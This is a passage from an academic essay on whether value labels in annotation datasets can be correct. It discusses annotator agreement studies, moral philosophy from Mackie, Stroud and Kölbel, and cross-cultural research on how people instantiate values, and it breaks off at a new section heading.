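People who received the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. This matters for value labels because crowdworkers usually receive only a brief description of each value. A detailed guide might raise their agreement too, though perhaps by less, since they have to apply dozens of definitions instead of one.

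The experiment shows that a guide can make people answer alike, but it could not show that the guide is right about hate speech. If a guide defined every tweet with a swear word as hateful, its users would probably agree almost perfectly. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing down the chosen view so that other people can examine and challenge it, but they do not claim that prescriptive labels are truer.

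However, readers can challenge a particular label only if they know which part of the guide produced it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators do not usually record this, and proposes that they report the relevant guidelines with each label. For the bus sentence, this record would show whether a curator saw no concern for others in the text, or saw it but applied the rule about the dominant value.

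### High agreement on narrow tasks

Two recent studies of values gave annotators more tightly defined questions and report agreement of about 0.8, well above anything the crowdworkers or the 66 experts achieved.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) examines whether the advice language models give matches the values they endorse. Two people labelled 240 texts written by GPT-4o for Schwartz's ten values, recording whether each value was present and whether the text encouraged it, discouraged it or stayed neutral. Cohen's kappa for these combined judgements was 0.81. For presence alone, the paper reports 0.81 in the appendix but 0.75 in the main text.

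The study's definitions exclude many borderline cases. Comfort and relief from stress count as hedonism only if enjoyment is the main goal, and benevolence requires advice that puts a particular close person's welfare first. ValueJudge, the study's automatic labeller, uses the same definitions but has even stricter instructions. It should mark a value as present only if removing that value would change the recommendation, and should leave it out in doubtful cases.

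The austerity argument shows how much a rule like this removal test can change a label. Reducing the deficit is a reason for austerity only if one believes it is good to have no debts, but the argument still works without the wish for a stable society. The test would therefore keep "have no debts" and drop "have a stable society", although the reference label includes both. Neither label is a mistake, because the removal test identifies what an argument depends on, while the crowdworkers were asked what a speaker might say in its defence.

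Strict rules can thus raise agreement by replacing a question that people answer differently with one they answer alike. Agreement was lower on a looser question in the same study, with a kappa of 0.53 when two annotators judged whether 202 rewritten scenarios were appropriate to their intended values.

*MAVEN* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring guide to rate news and social media items that combine text and images on peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Scores range from −2 for content that strongly violates a value to +2 for content that strongly supports it. Eight annotators with East Asian, European, African, Central Asian and American backgrounds scored 600 items independently. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, ranged from 0.757 for justice to 0.878 for development.

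This agreement among people from different cultures is less impressive because the same eight people had already reviewed the 600 items as part of a set of 1,157. In that review, they started from labels proposed by three AI models and discussed the contested cases until a senior annotator formed a consensus. The models' labels were hidden when the eight people scored the 600 items, but they could still remember what the group had decided.

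Zhao and colleagues credit the scoring guide for the stable judgements. But the three AI models used the same guide without any discussion, and they agreed with one another only weakly, with a kappa of 0.29. People may well apply a guide more consistently than these models did, but the models' weak agreement suggests that the discussions mattered too. Having the group score new items it had never discussed would show how much the discussions contributed.

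### Seeing values or learning a convention

Training could raise agreement, as measured by alpha, by teaching people to notice things that are really in the text, such as an unstated appeal to humility. It could also raise alpha by teaching them a convention, like which side of the road to drive on.

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that fits both explanations. Five project members used the same detailed instructions to judge whether 150 German passages contained moralisations, where a moral value is invoked to support a demand. Two student assistants with a few months' experience found moralisations in 23 to 24 percent of the passages. Three researchers with more than a year on the project found them in 38 percent on average, and agreed with one another more.

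Becker and colleagues suggest that the everyday idea of moralising is narrower than the project's definition, which people adopt as they become familiar with it. That sounds like learning a convention, but they also conclude that experts recognise more implicit moralisations, which sounds like better perception. Since all five annotators had the same written instructions, the experienced ones must have relied on something else as well, probably earlier discussions and examples. If so, part of the rule was never written down, which weakens the main advantage that Röttger and colleagues see in prescriptive labels.

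In the project's reference labels, which came from several rounds of review, 73 of the 150 passages (49 percent) are marked as moralisations. Even the experienced members found fewer when they worked alone.

A convention can still be useful. Someone comparing manifestos from 12 countries needs annotators to label similar sentences the same way, even if another rule would have worked equally well. But labels that follow a convention don't show that the bus sentence, for instance, appeals to security and not to universalism.

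Comparing independently trained teams could help separate the two explanations. Suppose two teams start from Schwartz's definitions, write their own guides, train without contact and label the same new texts. If alpha is 0.75 both within each team and between them, their agreement does not depend on who wrote the guide. If it is 0.75 within each team but 0.45 between them, much of the agreement within each team comes from that team's own conventions.

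The Joint Research Centre's project came close to such a comparison. Its organisers searched for similar passages that different language groups had labelled differently. But the groups had shared a guide and weekly rulings from the start, and the language leads then discussed the differences to make the labels consistent.

Researchers could also train one team to choose the most explicit value and another to choose the value behind the speaker's ultimate purpose. If the first team agreed on security for the bus sentence and the second agreed just as strongly on universalism, the researchers could not tell from this agreement which label was correct.

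Even independent teams might agree only because they had learned the same theory. A stronger test is whether the labels predict something the annotators did not know. Scharfbillig and colleagues made a start by comparing value patterns in manifestos with the parties' ideologies. Ecological parties emphasised care for nature, conservative parties tradition, and liberal parties self-direction. These results are reassuring, but the test was easy to pass, since counting words such as "climate" would also pick out the ecological parties. Averages over whole manifestos can also be right when many individual labels are wrong. In addition, these averages came from a program trained on the dataset rather than directly from the experts' labels.

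They also tested whether neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle appear in the same sentence more often than opposing ones. Some do, such as hedonism and stimulation, which occur together 1.42 times as often as expected by chance. But power and its neighbour achievement occur together at only 0.47 times the chance rate, slightly below the 0.52 for power and its opposite, universalism. The rule about the dominant value may be responsible, because an annotator who has to choose between two closely related values will seldom record both. If so, the rule was meant to make the labels more consistent but also removed some of the evidence needed to test them.

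Readers' reactions would be a more demanding test of the labels. If the bus sentence appeals mainly to security, people who rank security highly should tend to find it more persuasive than people who put universalism first. Appeals can fail for other reasons, so researchers would need many texts and many readers, whose values they could measure with Schwartz's questionnaire. They could then compare how well the experts' and crowdworkers' labels predict which texts persuade which readers. If the experts' labels predicted this better, their training would have taught them something about the texts. If both sets did equally well, the experts' labels would be more consistent but no more accurate.

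## If values are subjective, are value labels subjective too?

A label can be accurate only if there is a correct answer for it to match. Homayounirad and colleagues doubt that there is always a single correct answer, partly for philosophical reasons. They write that annotators naturally disagree about the values behind an argument "due to the subjective nature of valuing", and they cite two philosophers in support. Mackie (1977), in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*, argued that there are no objective values. Stroud (1988), in *The Study of Human Nature and the Subjectivity of Value*, asked whether anyone could consistently believe this.

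Even if only people's attitudes make equality worth more than security, it does not follow that only attitudes can decide whether an argument appeals to equality or to security. That second question is about what somebody has said, not about what is worth caring about.

### Mackie's two arguments

Mackie accepts that people value things and often value the same things. If everyone prized loyalty, it would be what he calls an intersubjective value, but "intersubjectivity is not objectivity". On his view, loyalty would be an objective value only if something apart from people's attitudes backed it up.

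Another philosopher, R. M. Hare, had doubted that objective backing for values would make any difference. He imagined two worlds where people cared about exactly the same things, one with objective values and one without, and could see no difference between them. Mackie replies that the worlds differ in how people come to care about something new. With objective values, someone could come to care about loyalty by finding out that it is valuable, whereas without them the person would simply have developed a new feeling.

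Mackie's argument from relativity starts from moral disagreement:

1. Moral codes differ between societies, periods and social classes, and the differences are often hard to resolve.
2. Perhaps there are objective moral facts, and some societies perceive them less well than others. Or perhaps people's moral views simply reflect the way of life they take part in.
3. Ways of life explain the differences better, so the differences give us a reason to doubt that there are objective moral facts.

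Philosophy Level's *Mackie's Argument from Relativity* quotes Mackie's description of the variation as "a fact of anthropology", from which no view about the status of values follows. The argument depends on which explanation of the variation is better. In Mackie's example of monogamy, it seems unlikely that one society has access to the moral facts about marriage while another lacks it. It seems more likely that monogamy developed in one place and not in the other, and that moral approval followed.

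The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* describes two replies. Opponents can argue that societies disagree less than they seem to, because they share deeper principles. They can also accept the disagreement but explain it differently, for instance by self-interest or poor reasoning, which also cause disagreement about plain facts.

The argument from queerness is about what objective values would have to be like:

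1. People who call an act wrong normally mean that there is a reason not to do it, whatever anyone happens to want.
2. For this to be objectively true, the act itself would have to contain a kind of demand, or "not-to-be-doneness".
3. Such a demand would be unlike anything else in the universe, and people would need a special faculty to detect it.
4. It is therefore more reasonable to believe that no such demands exist.

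Mackie's example is Plato's Form of the Good, which anyone will pursue once they know it, whatever they wanted before. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the claim about a special faculty depends on the claim about strange properties, since ordinary perception would be enough to detect ordinary properties.

Philosophers disagree about how much Mackie meant to reject. On the standard reading, he thought that moral values do not exist, because they would have to be objective and no values are. Harvard's *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a lecture handout, compares moral values to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, argues that this reading is wrong. By his count, Mackie states 46 times in one chapter that there are no objective values and never states that there are no moral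 values. Berker concludes that Mackie thought moral values exist but depend on human concerns.

On either reading, Mackie leaves room for correct evaluations. Berker notes that Mackie accepts that people can judge things truly or falsely against agreed standards, as when they grade apples or award prizes at sheepdog trials. No objective fact requires large red apples to get the top grade, but if that is the agreed standard, an inspector who gives the top grade to a small green apple has made a mistake.

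### Replies from realists, and a position in between

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), Ronald Dworkin denied that Mackie could assess morality from outside. He argued that someone who says torture is not objectively wrong has taken a position on torture and needs moral reasons for it, and that facts about strange properties cannot supply those reasons.

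Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), rejected Mackie's picture of what an objective value would be. Nagel thought that pain is bad in the sense that anyone has a reason to want it to stop, and that this badness is not a mysterious extra property of pain. David Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) defends the existence of moral facts while accepting that they are unlike other facts. Enoch argues that people cannot decide what to do without assuming that some choices really are better than others. He thinks this is as good a reason for belief as the one scientists have for believing in electrons, which is that they cannot explain their observations without them.

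Anyone who shares Mackie's doubts would have to concede a lot to accept Dworkin's and Enoch's replies. They can answer Enoch that an assumption may be indispensable and still false, and they can answer Dworkin that someone who denies that witches exist has not taken a position on how witches should behave.

David Wiggins and John McDowell developed a position between Mackie's and the realists'. In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), McDowell compared values with colours. Nobody could explain what red is without mentioning how red things look to people, yet someone who calls a ripe lemon red is wrong. Values might likewise depend on human feelings even though people can be wrong about them. The important difference for McDowell was that a red thing merely causes people to see it as red, while a good thing merits approval, just as a dangerous thing merits fear. Such responses can be mistaken,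 since a person can fail to fear a danger or can fear something harmless.

Wiggins (2005), in *Objectivity in ethics; two difficulties, two responses*, answers both of Mackie's arguments. He treats them as a challenge to look more closely at the resources people have for reasoning about ethics. On this view, disputes about value have better and worse answers, which people reach by refining their responses and giving each other reasons. Mackie could object that if two groups refined their responses in different directions, nothing would show which had gone wrong.

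### What Stroud argued

Stroud writes that he "strongly resist[s]" the subjectivity of value, though his title and his citation alongside Mackie suggest that he defends it. He uses "subjectivism" for the view that there are no evaluative facts, so that nobody can be correct or incorrect in valuing one thing above another. He grants that this view is close to orthodoxy and hard to avoid, but argues that nobody can consistently arrive at it.

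Subjectivists claim that nothing in the world is good or bad, but that people think some things are. They cannot drop the second claim, because without such thoughts there would be nothing to be a subjectivist about. So they must be able to recognise these thoughts.

Suppose a subjectivist sees a man react to a murder. The man's unpleasant feeling counts as disapproval only if he thinks the murder was bad, since spoiled food causes unpleasant feelings too. Stroud believes that people can attribute this thought to someone else only if they take some things to be bad themselves, just as they can attribute beliefs about green only if they take some things to be green. But a consistent subjectivist no longer takes anything to be bad, and so cannot recognise the attitudes that the theory calls subjective.

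Stroud says he has tried to make this plausible, not to prove it, and it is open to doubt. An anthropologist can surely learn which places a community holds sacred without believing that anything is sacred. Stroud's discussion of ghosts and centaurs suggests a reply. Philosophers have traditionally explained such ideas as compounds of simpler ones that people do apply to the world, but he thinks the idea of value has no simpler, non-evaluative parts. Perhaps the anthropologist relies on her own idea of what deserves respect.

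Even if the argument works, it does not show that values are objective. Stroud distinguishes what people cannot consistently think from what cannot be true, and he draws a conclusion only about the first. He blames the impasse on the assumption that values must be either subjective or objective.

The lecture is therefore poor support for the claim that values are subjective. Homayounirad and colleagues may have meant something weaker, because they refer to the subjective nature of *valuing*. Berker points out that "value" can mean something worth valuing, something that people do value, or the act of valuing it. People certainly do value things, and Stroud calls it a fact of the world that they value some things more than others. But that fact gives no reason to expect disagreement about what a text appeals to.

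Stroud's lecture also describes a man looking at a white wall under a blue light. An observer who knows about the light can correctly say that the man believes the wall is blue, even though it is white. Stroud argues that people can likewise correctly attribute a value judgement to someone without sharing it. If he is right, annotators need some values of their own to recognise an appeal to loyalty, but they need not care about loyalty themselves.

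### Facts about subjective things

People often use "subjective" for two different things, which Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, separates. Something is ontologically subjective if it exists only in someone's experience, like a headache. A claim is epistemically subjective if its truth depends on the attitudes or tastes of the people who judge it. The two can come apart in both directions:

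| Claim | Does its subject exist only in minds? | Does its truth depend on the judge's attitudes? |
|---|---|---|
| Everest is higher than Mont Blanc | No | No |
| Everest is more beautiful than Mont Blanc | No | Yes |
| Alice has a headache | Yes | No |

Alice's headache exists only in her mind, but whether she has one is a matter of fact, and a doctor who says she is pretending may be wrong. Everest exists independently of anyone's mind, yet two climbers can disagree about whether it is beautiful, and nothing can settle their disagreement.

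Suppose a union leader tells workers to stay on strike because they owe loyalty to the colleagues who stood by them. Whether loyalty is worth the lost wages may depend on who is judging, but she appealed to loyalty no matter who judges the speech. Mackie could agree that she did, and so could an employer who thinks loyalty among strikers is a vice.

It can be a fact that someone appeals to something even if that thing doesn't exist. Historians of chemistry can establish that an eighteenth-century author explained rust by phlogiston, although there is no phlogiston. The Harvard handout makes the same point about morality. Even if nothing is right or wrong, it can still be true that a professor *believes* it is wrong to fail students for fun. So even the most sweeping reading of Mackie doesn't change whether claims about what people believe or appeal to are true.

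Value labels could be subjective even if values were objective. Suppose that realists are right, and equality and security are both objectively valuable. The multi-party argument still doesn't mention either of them, and knowing that both are valuable would not show Alice and Bob which one the writer had invoked.

Annotator disagreement is thus not evidence for Mackie's view, and his arguments give no reason to expect it. In some tasks, however, the label does depend on the annotator's own moral views. To say whether a news item *supports* justice, an annotator has to decide what justice requires. Asking only whether the journalist appeals to justice avoids this, as long as annotators share an understanding of the word.

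### Can two annotators disagree without either being wrong?

Some disagreements about labels may still involve no mistake. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) gives the standard definition of such a disagreement, in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither is at fault. In Kölbel's example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, Felicity thinks the reverse, and both have looked carefully at plenty of paintings.

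A short proof seems to rule out disagreements in which neither person is mistaken, though most people find such cases easy to imagine. Suppose Alice believes that an argument appeals to equality, and Bob believes that it does not. If it does, Bob's belief is untrue, and if it does not, Alice's is. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken. The proof does not depend on the subject, so it applies to judgments about Matisse as well as to judgments about equality.

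Kölbel considers the main ways out:

- **Someone is wrong after all.** Perhaps Olivia and Felicity have both reasoned perfectly, and one of them has a false belief anyway. Kölbel finds it puzzling that a flawless method could lead someone to a false belief. If the evidence was too weak, a flawless thinker should have held back from an opinion.
- **They do not really disagree.** Perhaps Olivia only means that she prefers Matisse, and Felicity that she prefers Picasso. Both are then right, but they have stopped talking about the same thing. Kölbel objects that someone can later decide that Matisse was never better while still accepting that they used to prefer him.
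- **Truth depends on perspective.** Kölbel favours this answer. The claim that Matisse is better can be true from Olivia's perspective and false from Felicity's, and a mistake is a belief that is untrue from one's own perspective.

Kölbel does not extend this freedom to every topic. If one person counts 25 chairs in a room and another counts 24, at least one has miscounted. Competent speakers know that the number of chairs is not up to them, and that others may find chocolate ice cream disgusting. He traces the difference to the way some beliefs are tied to the person who holds them. Someone who calls the ice cream delicious but never has the slightest inclination to eat it hasn't understood the word "delicious". People differ in what they are inclined to eat, so Kölbel says it would be "crazy" to demand that they agree on what is delicious.

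By this test, value labels look more like judgements about chairs than judgements about ice cream. Annotators can say that the union leader appealed to loyalty without feeling any inclination to strike, so their judgement is not tied to their own motives in the way that a judgement about ice cream is. If researchers asked instead whether the speech appealed *to the annotator*, the judgement would be tied to the annotator's motives, and annotators could give different answers without anybody being wrong.

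Depending on the form of the question, annotators can also give different answers without disagreeing. When Epstein and colleagues' raters score how strongly a post expresses humility, each could take the question to be about their own impression, in which case two different scores would both be true. Kiesel and colleagues asked whether a value *might* be a speaker's justification. Universalism and achievement are both possible justifications, so Alice's yes to the first and Bob's yes to the second can both be correct. But if the question is taken literally, Bob's no to universalism cannot be correct.

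Davies (2021), in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism*, argues against explaining faultless disagreement by special kinds of words, such as "tasty". If that is right, we can't tell whether people could disagree without fault about the label "appeals to equality" unless we know what they are using it for. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that even moral realists can accept some faultless disagreements about morality, if being faultless means having reasoned well.

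Researchers also have a practical reason not to assume too soon that nobody is wrong. Kölbel agrees with the philosopher Huw Price that people argue, and so exchange evidence, because they assume that at least one of them has made a mistake. If researchers decide in advance that disagreements about values are faultless, they have little reason to ask Bob why he thought of security, and they might never discover that he had misread the argument or noticed something Alice missed.

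### Four things that could make a label true

To call a label wrong, we need to know what would make it right. Suppose a councillor tells a public meeting, "We should keep the library open, because it has been the heart of this village for a hundred years." She privately hopes to be remembered as the woman who saved it. Most of the villagers she persuades are worried about lonely neighbours, who use the library as a meeting place. A research team later labels the speech with a guide that counts any defence of a public service as concern for all members of society.

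| What makes the label true | What would settle it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's motive | Her diary | Public image |
| The best reading of her words | The words and their context | Tradition |
| The effect on the audience | Which villagers she persuades | Benevolence: caring |
| The coding convention | The guide | Universalism: concern |

Nobody here has been careless. The four labels answer four different questions, and all four can be correct.

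A speaker's hidden motive is a poor guide to what an argument appeals to. Even if the councillor wanted to protect her reputation, she could hardly have offered that as a reason for the village to keep its library, and nobody in the hall heard her do so. The reason she wanted her listeners to recognise is a better guide, and it is usually closer to her words, since speakers choose words to be understood. It can still differ from the best reading of those words, as when someone phrases a point badly or uses a code that only some listeners know.

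*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), by the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, presents a formal theory of argument in which the outcome depends on the audience. Each argument promotes a value, some arguments attack others, and each audience ranks the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Homayounirad and colleagues cite Bench-Capon when they define value-laden arguments.

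Suppose the library speech promotes tradition, and another councillor replies that the village should close the library to avoid debt. The two arguments attack each other, and the one that prevails for each villager is the one promoting the value that villager ranks higher, tradition or freedom from debt. If both arguments promoted the same value, the ranking could not decide between them.

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it survives for every audience, and subjectively acceptable if it survives for at least one. Mackie would call this kind of objectivity intersubjective, because it depends entirely on how audiences rank values. The framework can represent rational people who understand the same arguments and agree on which value each one promotes, but reach different conclusions only because they rank those values differently.

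The framework takes these value labels as given, however, and does not provide a way to find them. One could infer an argument's label from the audiences that accept it, but their acceptance is better treated as evidence for the label than as what makes it true. If acceptance made the label true, the library speech would promote caring because it persuaded the villagers who rank caring highly. But the same speech might persuade different people in the next village, and its label would then have to change. An appeal can also fail. The union leader has still appealed to her workers' loyalty even if they all go back to work the next morning.

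A coding guide can make a label correct by **convention**, just as grading rules make an apple first class. This is the least mysterious kind of truth in the table, and Berker shows that Mackie did not object to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mackie's similar view that the practices of chess and promising create real requirements for those who take part. An annotator who knows the guide's rule about public services but labels the speech only as tradition has broken that rule.

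The drawback is that a correct label may reveal little about the speech. If the guide labeled every argument about libraries as universalism, researchers who want to know how often politicians appeal to tradition would undercount. The austerity argument's label for personal security has the same problem, since it follows the taxonomy correctly but few readers would have thought of it on their own.

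This leaves the **best reading**, the one that the words and their context best support, which is probably what most people have in mind when they ask which value an argument appeals to. On this reading, the library speech clearly appeals to tradition, because the councillor's reason is that the library has been there for a century, and its age would be irrelevant if tradition did not matter. Such a label can be wrong, and it does not depend on anyone's private thoughts or change with the audience.

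If researchers do not tell annotators which of these to look for, two annotators may use the same word to answer different questions. Alice may be guessing at the author's motive while Bob looks for the best reading. Their labels would differ even if they agreed about every fact and every value.

### The missing premise

The best reading is harder to find when the author leaves out the step that would name a value. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. The multi-party argument is one:

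- *Stated premise:* A multi-party system would bring fresh ideas to the forefront.
- *Conclusion:* We should adopt a multi-party system.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone, so the reader has to add something. One addition always works: "If a multi-party system would bring fresh ideas to the forefront, we should adopt one." The argument is now logically valid, and it still doesn't contain a value. Logic requires only this bare conditional. Anyone who wants to know *why* fresh ideas are a reason has to add more than logic demands, and several additions do the job:

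| Added premise | Value |
|---|---|
| New ideas come from people whom the old parties ignored, and everyone deserves to be heard | Universalism |
| New ideas solve problems, and a country should be good at solving its problems | Achievement |
| New ideas solve problems, and people are safer when problems get solved | Personal security |
| Novelty makes public life more interesting | Stimulation |

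All four reconstructions connect the premise to the conclusion. This difficulty differs from the one Mackie raised, because the words would still fit all four even if everyone agreed on the worth of equality, achievement, security and novelty.

A good reconstruction should use the premise that the author stated. If Alice added only that all groups should have a party of their own, the argument wouldn't need fresh ideas, because equal representation would be a reason for more parties even if none of them had a new idea. Her reading works only if she also says that fresh ideas matter because they show that neglected people are being heard. A good reconstruction should also add no more than it needs. Bob's reading goes from solved problems to personal security, while the achievement reading needs only the solved problems. These considerations favour achievement over personal security, and perhaps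 over universalism, but they are a matter of degree.

The usual advice is to be charitable, which means choosing the version that makes the argument strongest. Drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson, Stroud argues that some charity is unavoidable, because nobody can interpret other people without assuming that they share many of the interpreter's beliefs. An interpreter can attribute an obviously false belief to someone, but only with an explanation of how they came to hold it. An annotator would need a good reason to conclude that the author wants fresh ideas because those ideas would overthrow the state.

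But charity still depends on the reader's own values, because which version is strongest depends partly on which values one finds important. If Alice thinks equality is the best reason to have many parties, she will find the universalist version stronger, and charity will lead her to attribute it to the author. Bob, who worries more about safety, can follow the same advice and choose a different label. This could partly explain why Epstein and colleagues' raters tended to see some of their own values in posts. If values are subjective, their subjectivity does affect labels here, because readers use their own values to infer what the text leaves unstated. The effect disappears when the author states it.

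Annotators can reduce the effect by asking which version would seem strongest to the *author*, or to the people the author was addressing. This question is about other people's values, so annotators can answer it correctly without sharing them. They also need evidence about those people, which usually has to come from context.

If the author was replying to someone who said that farmers and immigrants have no voice in parliament, universalism would be the natural reading. If the reply was to a complaint that the government had failed for ten years to mend the roads, the natural reading would be achievement. If the author goes on to praise small parties for making elections less dull, the value is probably stimulation. A single neighbouring sentence can help an annotator identify the value more than any amount of charitable interpretation, and asking the author "Why is that good?" can help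 even more.

Annotators of the multi-party argument had no neighbouring sentence to read and nobody to ask, so they could not distinguish between two possibilities. The author may have had equality in mind, in which case there was a fact about the intended appeal and the annotators lacked the evidence for it. Or the author may have thought only that fresh ideas are a good thing. In that case, the author would have worked out an answer on the spot if asked why, and a different question might have produced a different answer.

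## Do values mean the same thing in every context?

Even when the context makes an author's reason clear, the author and the annotator may understand the value behind it differently. Schwartz's theory allows for little such difference. Kiesel and colleagues quote his definition, in which a value "transcends specific situations", so someone who cares about equality cares about it at work, at home and when voting. A universal value taxonomy depends on something like this claim, because if equality meant one thing in a Chinese post about incomes and another in an American argument about schools, annotators would be using the same label for two different things.

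### Shared values, different acts

The survey evidence for a shared set of values is strong. Psychologists ask people how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives, then look at which ratings rise and fall together. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) report in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* that the same values group together in more than 80 countries. People in more than 50 countries also rank the values similarly, with benevolence, universalism and self-direction at the top and tradition and power at the bottom. On average, a person's country explains only 2 to 12 percent of the differences between individuals' ratings.

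However, these surveys ask about abstract words. Turkish people value equality as much as people in other European countries, but they support gender equality less. In most of those countries, people who value equality more also tend to support gender equality more, while in Turkey the link is slightly negative. Hanel and colleagues use the term "instantiations" for the concrete acts and situations through which people understand a value. Equality between men and women is an instantiation of equality for many Europeans, but apparently for fewer Turks.

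Gregory Maio, who co-wrote the study, had proposed in 2010 that people represent values on three levels. The top level contains the relations between values, as in Schwartz's circle, the middle level contains the individual values and their importance to the person, and the bottom level contains the instantiations. Surveys of how important values are to people cover only the top two levels, so two people can give identical answers about protecting the environment while one is thinking of recycling and the other of saving water. Scharfbillig and colleagues reconcile the findings in the same way, treating values as widely shared but expressed differently depending on context.

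### From the value to the act and back

Hanel and colleagues first asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, mostly students, to describe situations in which a given value mattered. Brazilians from the dry north-east mentioned saving water for the environment more often than the British did, while the British mentioned recycling more often. Sixty-two percent of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 percent of the Indians. Answers also varied widely within each country. Across 23 values, only seven acts in Brazil and seven in the United Kingdom came up in at least half of the answers about a value. In India none did, although participants there answered in English, a second language for most of them.

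The second study reversed the task, which made it much more like value labelling. It showed 677 students in Brazil and the United Kingdom an act and asked which of six values it promoted most. For 86 of 137 acts, students in both countries clearly favoured the value that had originally prompted the act. The British recognised saving water as environmental protection even though they had seldom thought of it themselves. Hanel and colleagues compare this to the way most people know that a penguin is a bird, though few think of one when asked to name a bird.

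Some acts, however, received very different answers:

| Act | Most common answer in Brazil | Most common answer in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Living your own life and not following the crowd | Self-discipline, 84% | Freedom, 83% |
| Travelling | Pleasure, 84% | Freedom, 75% |
| Keeping a good work-life balance | Success, 73% | A varied life, 79% |
| Customer service | Social justice, 61% | Helpfulness, 83% |

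Freedom and self-discipline lie in opposing regions of the circle, so a British annotator who read a Brazilian's praise for not following the crowd could get even the broad region wrong. Differences between the Portuguese and English names of the values may explain some of these gaps. But the test was easier than value labelling usually is, because the researchers drew the five alternative values at random. Recycling is easier to connect with the environment when the alternatives are success and obedience than when they include being responsible and living in harmony with nature.

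*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that different values can lead to the same behaviour. A labeller who sees only the act therefore has to infer the value behind it. For example, people in the Indian region that Hanel and colleagues studied conserve water every day, yet hardly anyone there mentioned it as a way to protect the environment. The researchers suggest that people may see a water shortage as a personal problem rather than an environmental one.

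Suppose ten arguments from Wales and ten from this part of India all say that people should save water. Eight of the Welsh arguments rest on care for nature and two on a household's need for water, while two of the Indian arguments rest on care for nature and eight on household need. If three Welsh annotators label all 20 as care for nature, they will agree perfectly but be right about only eight of the Welsh arguments and two of the Indian ones.

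The annotation method can make this problem better or worse. Kiesel and colleagues asked their workers about every value, so the workers only had to recognise an unfamiliar example of a value, as in the second study. Scharfbillig and colleagues' experts had to notice values in running text and highlight them. That task is closer to the first study, in which people from different places thought of different acts.

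Context can also connect values that are not neighbours on the theory's circle, such as hedonism and tradition. In Scharfbillig and colleagues' data, a sentence labelled with hedonism is 2.41 times as likely as chance to carry a tradition label too. The researchers attribute this to references to traditional festivities and national celebrations, where people enjoy themselves by keeping a custom.

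### Equality as a contested concept

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie offered a reason to expect disagreement about a value's meaning even among people who share a language and a country. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he argued that people can dispute the proper use of certain concepts endlessly and still be reasonable. His examples included art, democracy and social justice. He set out seven conditions, which one can apply to equality:

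| Gallie's condition | Equality |
|---|---|
| The concept credits something with a valued achievement | Calling a society equal is usually praise |
| The achievement has several parts | Equal rights, equal opportunities and equal incomes |
| People can reasonably weigh the parts differently | Some put rights first and others incomes |
| Changing circumstances can alter the concept in unforeseen ways | Campaigners extended equal rights to women and later to disabled people |
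| Each side knows that others dispute its use | Defenders of equal opportunity argue with defenders of equal incomes |
| All sides look back to an exemplar whose authority they accept | Perhaps the long history of revolts against inherited privilege |
| Competition between the sides helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved | Rival movements may each have extended it |

Suppose a politician says everyone should pay the same rate of tax. An annotator who thinks of equality as equal treatment will say this appeals to equality. An annotator who thinks of equality in terms of incomes may disagree, because a flat tax leaves large gaps between rich and poor. An annotation guide could settle the label by defining equality, but if Gallie is right, any definition precise enough to do so would take a side in the dispute.

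In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguishes the concept of justice from particular conceptions of it. People with rival conceptions can agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims, but disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Likewise, an annotator can recognise that a politician is presenting a single tax rate as a form of equality, even if the annotator thinks it a poor form. The label then depends on the speaker's conception, and the annotator does not have to decide whose conception is best.

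This reply works well when speakers name the value or explain what they mean by it. It is less helpful when a speaker says only that everyone should pay the same rate, because the speaker might care about equality, simplicity or economic growth. It is also debatable whether equality meets Gallie's last two conditions, which he used to distinguish a contested concept from a word that people use in two senses. If the two annotators are using the word in different senses, separate labels for equal treatment and equal incomes would remove their disagreement.

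### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy, another British philosopher, argues for holism about reasons, the view that a feature counting in favour of an act in one context may count for nothing in a second and against the act in a third. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but not if you learn that the friend stole it from a library. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a bully's pleasure in tormenting someone makes the act worse.

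Holism makes it hard to infer a value from the features an argument mentions. Someone who cares about tradition can cite a library's age as a reason to keep it open. In an argument about fire safety, the age of its wiring is a reason to replace the wiring, and the value is security. An annotator or program that connects "a hundred years old" with tradition will mislabel the second argument.

Critics of holism reply that such examples leave out part of the reason. They say the full reason for returning the book is that you borrowed it from someone who had a right to lend it, and that this reason counts the same way everywhere. Dancy answers that a condition can enable something to be a reason without being part of that reason, just as oxygen lets a match start a fire but isn't what we would call the cause.

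Value labels can be valid whether or not Dancy's holism is true, because his claim concerns what really counts in favour of an act, while a label records what a speaker offers in its favour. Someone who defends bullying because the bully enjoys it has appealed to pleasure, even if that pleasure is no reason to bully. Holism is therefore a stronger objection to ranking a person's values once and for all than to labelling a text. It also shows why annotators need the whole argument rather than a list of the features it mentions.

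### Value lists for one setting at a time

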